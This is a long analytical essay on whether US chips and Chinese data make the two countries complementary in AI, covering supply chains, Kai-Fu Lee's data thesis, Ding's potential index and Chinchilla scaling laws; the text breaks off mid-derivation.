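# American Chips, Chinese Data and the Prospects for US–China Cooperation on AI Safety

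## What chips and data do, and what it means for two countries' strengths to be complementary

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). American companies design most of the world's AI chips, the processors that carry out the many parallel calculations AI requires. China has over a billion internet users, and commentators have long credited it with an advantage in training data, meaning the text, images, recordings and other records from which an AI model learns. These apparent strengths suggest that the two countries might gain by cooperating, with the United States contributing chips and China contributing data.

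In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Sun and Liu (2024), two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, divided AI development into data, computing power and algorithms. They put China ahead in data and the United States ahead in the other two, and concluded that cooperation would bring "resource complementarity". The claim about China's data is older and owes much to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued in 2018 that abundant data would help China catch up with the United States or overtake it.

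### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts with random parameters. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The data provide the correct answers, and the chips do the arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic, called compute, grows with the size of the model and the quantity of text.

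Few developers document a whole training run, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The first stage, pretraining, trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens. It ran for about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. A shorter stage on 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and a third taught the model to handle long documents. In post-training, which took about the last nine days, the model learned from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for success. The whole process took 56 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost $2.75 million. This run was small compared with the one for the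 largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters and which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens.

The final training run also accounts for only a minor part of a developer's need for chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share of research compute spending at about 10% for OpenAI, 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, another Chinese company. The estimates are too few and too uncertain to show much about how the companies differ, but all three spent most of the money on experiments, models that were never released, and generating artificial training data. Developers also need chips for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute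 in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. A shortage of chips therefore causes a country problems at every step, including after the model is finished, while a shortage of data matters mainly in training.

### Five kinds of data

"Chinese data" can mean several quite different things, and they are useful at different points.

Most pretraining data is web text. Web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, make up 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. To build it, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents. They discarded about 85% as spam, repetitive text, non-English text and the like, and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that discards can reach 90%. Developers in Beijing can download the same archive, so a country's population matters less for this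 kind of data than one might expect. The large share of internet data in English may also diminish the advantage of China's 1.1 billion users, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese firms do have an advantage in access. Many Chinese sites block foreign visitors or demand a Chinese phone number, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *The Weakest Link*, while Chinese firms meet fewer barriers on American sites.

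User records are the clicks, purchases, searches and camera footage that companies and governments collect, and they are well suited to training systems that recommend products or recognise faces. ARI counts over a billion internet users in China against 316 million in the United States, plus more than 700 million Chinese surveillance cameras, and infers that China can probably produce more data relevant to pretraining. That inference looks weak for language models, because the Olmo 3 pretraining mix consists of web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedias, and contains no purchase histories or camera footage. Footage could be more useful to a model that handles video. American platforms such as YouTube and Facebook also collect records from users in nearly every country, so counting each country's internet users leaves out much of the data American companies hold.

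Human-labelled examples are answers that people have written or graded for a model to imitate. Developers need millions of these, compared with trillions of tokens of raw text, but each one takes someone's time. The usual way to train models on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing an essay, required people to grade many outputs. For its V4 models, DeepSeek instead had the model grade outputs against written criteria, and found that "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" was enough. Cheap labour may therefore be less of a Chinese strength here than it looks.

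Machine-generated data, which comes from other models, makes up more than half of the 100-billion-token middle stage of Olmo 3's training. It includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and by QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SK Telecom in South Korea used stronger open models to write part of its training corpus, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. *It's All Training* (2026) compared three otherwise identical models of 600 million parameters, one trained on machine-written text, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational documents from the web. The model trained on machine-written text scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in answering questions. These models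 are tiny, and the result may not hold for large ones. Careless use of machine-written text can also do harm. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced pages out of its web data to avoid "model collapse", a degradation that can follow from training on other models' output. Still, generating text takes compute, so a country with plenty of chips and a good model can make some of the data it lacks, while a country with plenty of data has no comparable way to turn it into chips.

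Data from the physical world records what happens when machines move and handle things. Nobody can download it from a public archive, so it is the most plausible source of a lasting national advantage. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. But the number of robots is only a rough guide to the amount of useful data, because a model learns very little from a robot that repeats one weld all day.

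### Who makes an "American" chip

Nvidia, a Californian company, reported selling $193.7 billion worth of data-centre products in its 2026 fiscal year. It designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Its *2026 Annual Report* describes its supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia".

Once a chip is designed, a factory prints the design on a silicon wafer with lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern using light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each and take 18 months to build, according to the research group MacroPolo. ASML itself buys from some 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Only 12% of the machines of all types it sold in 2025 went to the United States, while 33% went to China for less advanced chips, according to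 Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

The wafers come mostly from TSMC in Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips. A processor also needs memory that can deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Memory has become the most expensive part, at about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 141 in the older H200.

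The step that limits chip production changes from year to year. In late 2024 it was packaging, and during 2025 it became memory. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. So the main limit on American chip companies that year was the capacity of factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The Korean factories depend on Dutch machines. SK Hynix plans to spend about $8 billion on ASML's EUV equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*).

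The last link is the data centre, where the United States itself leads. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

The American lead therefore combines domestic strengths in design, data centres and finance with manufacturing done largely by allies and partners. China's chip industry also depends on foreign suppliers. According to a forecast in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In the proposed bargain, Washington can permit or forbid the sale of finished chips, but it cannot promise a larger supply without companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the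 Netherlands.

### Three claims that share one word

People who call chips and data, or America and China, "complementary" may be making any of three claims.

In one sense, two inputs are complementary when having more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. If $Q(C,D)$ is the quality of a model built with compute $C$ and data $D$, this means that $\partial^2 Q/\partial C\,\partial D > 0$. ARI holds a strict version, on which AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input", or $Q=\min(C,D)$. That is probably too strict, since chips can produce some data, but more text is indeed of little use without the compute to train on it.

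Two countries' strengths can also be complementary in the sense that each has plenty of what the other lacks, so both gain from exchange. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) similarly argues that American makers of chips and algorithms and Chinese makers of applications can benefit from each other. Some exchange of this sort already happens. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American stock exchanges, as CSIS notes.

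The remaining claim is that two rivals may both want to avoid accidents, whatever each of them owns. Castro (2025) argues in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* that competition will continue, but that an accident with effects across borders would hurt both countries.

Two inputs can be complementary even when two countries' endowments of them are not. Suppose model quality follows the strict formula, $Q=\min(C,D)$, and country A has 10 units of chips and 10 of data while country B has 4 of each. A's model then has quality 10 and B's has quality 4. Chips and data are perfect complements in this formula, but the countries have no deal to make, because extra data wouldn't improve A's model and giving up chips would make it worse.

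Now suppose A has 10 units of chips and 4 of data, and B has 4 of chips and 10 of data. Each can build only a model of quality 4. If they swap 3 units of chips for 3 of data, each has 7 of both and can build a model of quality 7. (Real data are easier to share, since the giver keeps a copy, but the giver can't take them back.) Both countries gain from this swap, but the example doesn't involve safety. If an accident hurt only the country whose model caused it, the swap would be just as attractive, and neither country would have a stake in the other's precautions. The swap also may not happen. If each country cares only about its lead, $Q_A-Q_B$ for A and $Q_B-Q_A$ for B, whatever one gains the other loses, so no exchange can benefit both.

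Finally, suppose both countries have 10 of everything, so they have nothing to trade. Each country's model has a 20% chance of causing an accident in which both countries lose 8. A country can remove its own model's risk with a safety check, but it loses 2 by doing so. With no checks, each country expects to lose 3.2 (1.6 from each model). If both check, each loses only 2. They therefore have a common interest in safety even though their endowments aren't complementary, and this would be true whether or not chips could substitute for data. But a country that checks its own model loses 2 to save itself 1.6, so each does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does. Their common interest gives them a reason to agree, but they still need a way to make the agreement hold. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* describes a similar pressure in military AI, where racing may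 come at the expense of safety precautions and neither side is likely to accept binding limits.

Public arguments often fail to separate these claims. *Experts see complementary strengths in AI development between US, China* (Zhu, 2025), an article in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, reported that the two countries' different paths create openings for cooperation on both adoption and safety. Cooperation on adoption does follow if each side has products the other wants, but cooperation on safety needs a separate argument. Advocates also list different strengths. An article in the paper's Hong Kong edition (China Daily, 2024) credited the United States with leading in both chips and big data. *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation* (Wang, 2026) instead identified China's strength as using AI in industry.

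The exchange claim depends on how much Chinese data has improved AI models, how far the American lead in chips extends, and whether either government would trade one for the other. The claim about accidents depends on whether the two governments fear the same accidents, what safety work they can share without strengthening a rival, and how each could check that the other was keeping its promises. It is also unclear whether unequal strengths make such promises easier to agree on. A country that is behind may welcome limits on the race, or it may suspect that they would lock in the leader's advantage.

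## 2017 to 2019: the belief that Chinese data would decide the race

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised Beijing on AI policy called the match a "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council lists "massive data resources" among China's advantages and high-end chips among the things it lacks.

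Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, likened the plan to a letter to Santa, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives the full analysis. Still, the plan showed local officials, whose promotions depend on performance reviews, that Beijing would favour AI projects. Abroad, it made people ask whether China could overtake the United States, and Kai-Fu Lee gave the best-known answer.

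### Lee's argument

Lee had written a celebrated doctoral thesis on speech recognition, founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and run Google's business in China. He also had a financial interest in the answer, since his firm, Sinovation Ventures, invested almost entirely in China and put more into AI than into any other field. He made his case in *AI Superpowers* (2018), and more briefly in a Hoover Institution essay written with Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Paulson Institute in Chicago.

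The argument starts with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Lee and Sheehan held that this breakthrough had moved AI from an "age of discovery" into an "age of implementation", in which companies would make money by applying a known method to one industry after another. In a lecture at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said he could count only one real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research. He thought another was possible within ten years but saw no particular reason to expect it.

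If that is right, a country needs different things to succeed. Discovery depends on a small number of exceptional researchers, and Lee estimated that the United States had ten times as many of these as China. Implementation takes large numbers of competent engineers, whom China was training quickly. The share of papers in the top hundred AI journals and conferences written by people with Chinese names rose from 23.2% in 2006 to 42.8% in 2015, though some of them worked in America. Implementation also benefits from data. Lee and Sheehan claimed that a competent team with a lot of data will generally beat the world's best scientists with less. Their evidence was a 2001 paper by Michele Banko and Eric Brill on teaching programs to choose between easily confused words, which is narrow evidence for such a broad rule.

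The last step in the argument is that China produces the most data. In a widely quoted line from the book, Lee wrote that "where data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia." Many Chinese consumers never had credit cards and went straight from cash to paying by phone. They used their phones to buy vegetables, pay water bills, book buses and take out loans, and they took 68% of the world's rides on shared bicycles and in cars hailed by app. In the lecture, Lee estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and learned three to four times as much about each, which gave it about ten times the data.

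In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Pressman and Chandler (2018) took the book to mean that China would lead within a decade. Lee said in a talk at New York University that China could pull ahead in as little as two years (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*).

Lee's own essay contradicts the tenfold figure. He and Sheehan judged the two countries about even on the number of users, because the biggest American companies draw users from all over the world. That leaves only the difference in depth, a factor of three or four. They compared the countries on talent, data, companies and government policy, but left out semiconductors, where China was weakest, because they considered the technology complex and its future uncertain.

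### Why it was plausible

In 2018, companies trained most commercial AI systems for a single task, using examples that each came with the right answer. A shopping app recorded which products it showed each customer and which one the customer bought. A lender recorded each borrower's details and whether the borrower repaid. A face recognition company needed several photographs of each person, labelled by identity. Shoppers and borrowers supply the answers for free just by using the service. A rival can't download these records from a public archive, as it can with web pages, so the company with the most customers has data that others lack.

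Chips mattered too. Ding quotes XD Huang, a Microsoft researcher, who called graphics processors "the real weapon" and estimated that a speech recognition project would have taken four years longer without them. But a Chinese company could usually buy the same American processors as its competitors, so chips gave neither much of an advantage. This may be why data looked so decisive at the time.

Lee also cited the success of Chinese companies, saying in 2018 that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and drones were all Chinese. In 2017, Chinese start-ups raised 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 38% for American ones.

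### Ding's index

Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to quantify the comparison. He picked four drivers of AI development and found measures of each country's share of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four results into an "AI Potential Index" from 0 to 100.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
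| Hardware | Semiconductor market share; funding for makers of FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commerce | Number of AI companies; investment in them from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

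China led only in data and scored about half as much as the United States overall. Ding then considered an objection from Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, who thought data so important that it would outweigh everything else. Suppose data counts $w$ times as much as each of the other drivers. The other three scores add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the countries draw level when

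$$20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6,$$

which gives $w \approx 5.2$. (Ding put it more loosely, as "over four times".) So anyone who thought China was already ahead had to believe that data mattered more than five times as much as chips, and likewise for research and for commerce.

Ding called the index a first cut, and some of its measures are weak. He used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data because he couldn't find a figure for America's share of the world's data. That proxy leaves out the foreign users of American companies and the depth of Chinese records. The commerce score depends heavily on the years chosen, since China received 6.6% of investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016 but 48% of start-up funding in 2017.

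Taking an average also assumes that strength in one input can make up for weakness in another. Under the strict "weakest input" formula, China would score only 5.8, for its hardware, and the United States 5.5, for its data. A share of phone users and a share of chip sales aren't on the same scale, so these close scores don't show a tie. Still, the two-to-one American lead depends on how far inputs can replace one another, which can't be determined from the index.

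### Five dimensions of data

Sheehan, whom the Hoover essay's author note credits as Lee's co-author on *AI Superpowers*, returned to the subject in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019). He compared data to labour. A country with many workers may still have a weak economy if they lack skills or can't move to where the jobs are. Similarly, the amount of data alone is a poor indicator of its value for AI.

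He divided data into five dimensions. He found no clear winner on quantity. A new app could grow very fast among China's 800 million internet users, but WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, had levelled off at 1.1 billion users while Facebook had 2.3 billion. China led on depth, meaning how many of a person's activities leave a digital record, for the reasons Lee had given.

The United States led on data quality. American hospitals, companies and government offices had kept records in consistent digital form for years, while many of their Chinese counterparts still had paper records or unreliable figures. Sheehan gave the example of a system that predicts severe air pollution days. If officials had recorded past pollution wrongly, the system would learn the wrong patterns no matter how many records it had.

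The United States also led on the diversity of its data. A program trained on a billion Chinese faces will recognise Chinese people very well but may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Creemers and colleagues had made a similar point about language in 2017, arguing that a company with the world's best Chinese-language software can't necessarily sell it to speakers of other languages. Sheehan saw one possible advantage for China. Its consumers range from rich Shanghai professionals to poor farmers in Guizhou, so its companies might understand customers in other developing countries better than American companies do.

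China led on the last dimension, access to data from public places. City governments gave companies such as Alibaba data from traffic and security cameras, and face recognition companies worked with the police, in part to track the Uyghur minority. But many cameras had no AI attached, and the authorities often couldn't store or combine what they recorded. China's lead over America was also smaller than people supposed. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) interviewed Ding and compared China's much-discussed database of over a billion face images with the FBI's, which held more than 640 million.

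The economist Preston McAfee doubted even the advantage in depth. In his *Review of AI Superpowers*, he pointed out that Visa handles transactions on a scale similar to WeChat's payment service, and that two companies held nearly all the Chinese payment data, so other Chinese developers got little from it. In the book, Lee explained that American internet companies failed in China because the Chinese market was unlike any other. McAfee also argued that, if so, data from that market should be nearly useless anywhere else. (McAfee had worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, so he wasn't neutral either.) His argument is strong for shopping habits but weaker for street scenes or the human voice, where a model can learn a good deal that holds in every country.

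Military planners had a particular reason to care about this, because Beijing can demand data from private companies. *Messier than Oil* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that commercial data would do little for weapons and other operational systems, which need data specific to their environment. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn little about a shelled battlefield from records of city traffic. The CSET researchers thought the advantage in a given application would go to whichever country first had clean, labelled data for it, regardless of how much data each country had in total. Intelligence work is an exception, and a writer for War on the Rocks in 2020 expected records of people's contacts, employers and finances to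 remain a "gold mine" for it.

### Is data like oil?

The saying that data is the new oil goes back to 2006, according to Time, and the comparison is partly right. Farronato (2025), in *Data as the New Oil*, observes that crude oil became valuable once people had invented ways to drill and refine it, and that new technology has likewise made records that companies used to ignore valuable. But Lee's comparison with Saudi Arabia requires a closer similarity between data and oil. Saudi Arabia is powerful because it has a large share of something that everyone needs and that buyers use up, and data differs from oil in all three respects.

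When one person burns a barrel of oil, nobody else can. Any number of companies can use the same data at once, as the Washington think tank ITIF pointed out in *Sorry, Data Is Not the New Oil* (2018). Economists call such a good nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, worked out what this implies for production. Let $F(D,X)$ be what an economy produces from data $D$ and ordinary inputs $X$, such as workers and computers. A second set of workers and computers can use the same data as the first, so doubling $X$ alone doubles output:

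$$F(D,2X) = 2F(D,X).$$

If more data is useful at all, doubling both must then more than double output. Society therefore gains when many people use the same data, and a country that wants its data to give it an advantage over others has to stop them from using it. China did a good deal of this by blocking Facebook and Google and, through a 2017 law, stopping foreign firms from storing Chinese customers' data abroad. Ding also recognized that China could end up left out if the rest of the world pooled its data.

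Oil is also much the same wherever it comes from, while data is useful for some tasks and worthless for others. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource" (CSET, *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*). *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists this dependence on context among the basic economic properties of data.

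Additional data also brings diminishing returns. Suppose a company wants to know how often people click on an advertisement, and the true rate is 2%. After $n$ views, the typical error of its estimate is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / n}$, which is 1.4 percentage points after 100 views, 0.14 after 10,000 and 0.04 after 100,000. By 10,000 views the company can easily tell this advertisement from one with a 3% rate, so the next 90,000 views hardly change what it does. A tenfold advantage in data may therefore make little difference to the product. The advantage matters more where rare cases are important, as in driving, because even a huge collection may contain only a few examples of each.

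Lee and Sheehan reasonably replied that a small improvement can still win a market. A slightly better product attracts more users, who supply more data, which improves the product again. A company's commercial rewards from data can therefore grow even as each extra record improves its model less. But this works only in markets the company can reach, and in 2018 most Chinese internet companies were still confined to China.

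Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, complained that the analogy also gave Americans an excuse to oppose privacy laws, for fear of falling behind a China with no such limits (South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*). In fact, China had issued a national standard on personal information in January 2018, which Sacks considered stricter than European law in some ways.

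### Where Lee was right

Lee's thesis held up best for the kind of product he had described, consumer products trained on users' behaviour. Sheehan's more careful comparison still put China ahead on depth of data, and by 2019 he could cite TikTok as a Chinese app with a large following abroad. Lee was also right that a country could build valuable AI companies without making the underlying discoveries.

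His assumption that China would be better at spreading AI through the whole economy was less well supported. In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argued that China has been slow to adopt other information technologies across its industries, and that regulation and a shortage of skills hold it back. A country can have excellent payment apps while its factories and hospitals make little use of software.

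Lee had also said his forecast would fail if someone made another advance on the scale of deep learning, in which case he expected the United States to lead again. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, a year before his book came out. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the forecast looked poor, and in early 2025 The Wire China judged that the world Lee foresaw had not yet arrived. Sheehan better predicted the direction of change. He warned in 2019 that systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, could make user data less valuable and advanced chips more valuable. But larger language models, which learned mainly from text that anyone could collect, did the most to raise the value of chips.

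### Matching lists of strengths

While Lee's readers argued about who would win, others concluded from the same facts that each country could supply what the other lacked. *In the technology race to develop AI*, a 2018 opinion article by Sadler and Shen, listed three strengths for each country. China had a national strategy that attracted investment, huge amounts of consumer data, and governments willing to adapt roads and cities to AI. The United States had advanced hardware, the best universities, and a diverse population and workforce. Americans could therefore contribute expertise, and the Chinese could contribute data.

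Chinese engineers could certainly use American chips and training, but American companies had less use for Chinese data. Sadler and Shen themselves said that data from America's diverse population was invaluable for products meant to work worldwide, and American companies already had plenty of it. Chinese shopping records would mainly have helped companies sell to Chinese shoppers, in a market that Google had largely left in 2010 and Facebook couldn't enter. In practice, Chinese companies paid for American chips with money rather than data. Cross-border investment deals also increased between 2016 and 2017, from 19 to 31 for Chinese-backed deals in American AI start-ups and from 5 to 20 for American-backed deals in Chinese ones.

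Sadler and Shen wanted cooperation in order to develop AI faster, and their argument did not involve accidents. The two countries had little contact on safety. Ding counted one person from a Chinese institution among more than 150 at the 2017 Asilomar conference, a meeting in California on how to make AI beneficial. But there was also interest in AI safety in China. The State Council's plan called for China to develop ways of assessing and controlling AI's security risks by 2025, and researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent had co-written a book that discussed the principles agreed at Asilomar in detail.

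The US government already treated chips as a matter of national security. In 2015 it had stopped Intel from selling some of its powerful Xeon processors to China, and in September 2017 the White House blocked a Chinese state-backed fund from buying an American semiconductor company. Sadler and Shen considered such restrictions one of America's strengths because they kept Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

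## 2020 to 2023: scaling laws and the first controls on chips

Ding's index showed that the comparison between China and the United States depends on the importance of data relative to chips, but in 2018 he had no good measurement of that. Over the next four years, researchers measured it for language models, and compute turned out to matter more than Lee had supposed. In October 2022, the US government began restricting China's access to the chips that provide this compute.

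### How size and data affect a model

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and measured how well each one predicted text it hadn't seen. They used a measure called the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a 14% chance would have a loss of about 1.97, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

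The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The loss fell along smooth, predictable curves. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% when there was plenty of text, and doubling the text cut it by about 6% when the model was large enough. The model's shape, such as its number of layers, had little effect on the loss. Increasing only the model's size or only the text brought diminishing returns, and a model eight times larger needed about five times as much text to avoid a penalty.

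Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how much compute training takes. To make a prediction, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text.

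Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five and a half times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The reason is that a larger model learns more from each token, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the advice seems odd at first because the loss falls faster with data than with size. Developers largely followed the advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

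### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the large language models of the time were much too large for the amount of text used to train them. The researchers trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to look for the best model at each level of compute.

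"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. The researchers first trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They also set nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones because the budget ran out before they had seen much text, so the best size lay in between. Finally, the researchers fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2.

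Kaplan and colleagues reached a different result partly because of how they scheduled adjustments to the parameters during training. These adjustments are normally large at first and smaller towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took their results for short training from the middle of long runs, when the adjustments were still large. This made training on less text look worse than it is and distorted their estimate of how model size and data should grow. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

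To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. The researchers had only this pair of large models to compare, but the differences are big for models trained with the same compute.

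The new advice made text more valuable to whoever had the most chips. A developer with 100 times its rival's compute would want only about 3.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, but ten times as much under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Chinchilla, which raised the question of how much usable public text exists.

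### The formula and its constants

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, and $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited text. The researchers chose the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit their results, and published $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

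These constants were somewhat inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the position and colour of each point in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula fitted these results poorly. It also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the other two methods supported about 20.

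Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann's team had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best answer, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The refitted constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, which bring the recommendation back to around 20 tokens per parameter.

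### A worked example

Chinchilla has $N = 70$ billion and $D = 1.4$ trillion. With the published constants, its loss should be

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Suppose its developer gets ten times as much text but no more chips. Since $C \approx 6ND$, a model trained on ten times as many tokens can have only a tenth as many parameters, or 7 billion. The data term falls to 0.086, but the size term rises to 0.183. The loss therefore rises to 1.96, so the developer would do better to leave most of the new text unused.

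Suppose instead that it gets ten times the compute but no more text. It can then train a model with 700 billion parameters on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, for a loss of 1.89. If it can also find more text, it can increase both parameters and tokens by about 3.2 times and reach 1.86. The order is the same with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues:

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
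|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the text, same compute | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| Ten times the compute, same text | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the compute, text free to grow | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |

Small differences in loss like these can matter a lot. The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's.

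A surplus of text therefore does little for a developer that is short of compute. With the published constants, Chinchilla's developer could lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.93 by training a smaller model on about twice as much text. With the refitted constants, there is practically nothing to gain.

A shortage of text, however, wastes part of a lead in compute. The developer with 10 times the compute and no extra text reaches a loss of 1.89. With unlimited text, it could have reached the same loss with only about 3 times the original compute, or between 6 and 7 times on the refitted constants. The waste grows with the lead. A developer with 100 times the compute but no extra text would do only as well as one with unlimited text and about 6 times the compute, or about 20 times on the refitted constants.

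This supports the claim that compute and data are complementary inputs. Since $N = C/(6D)$, the formula becomes

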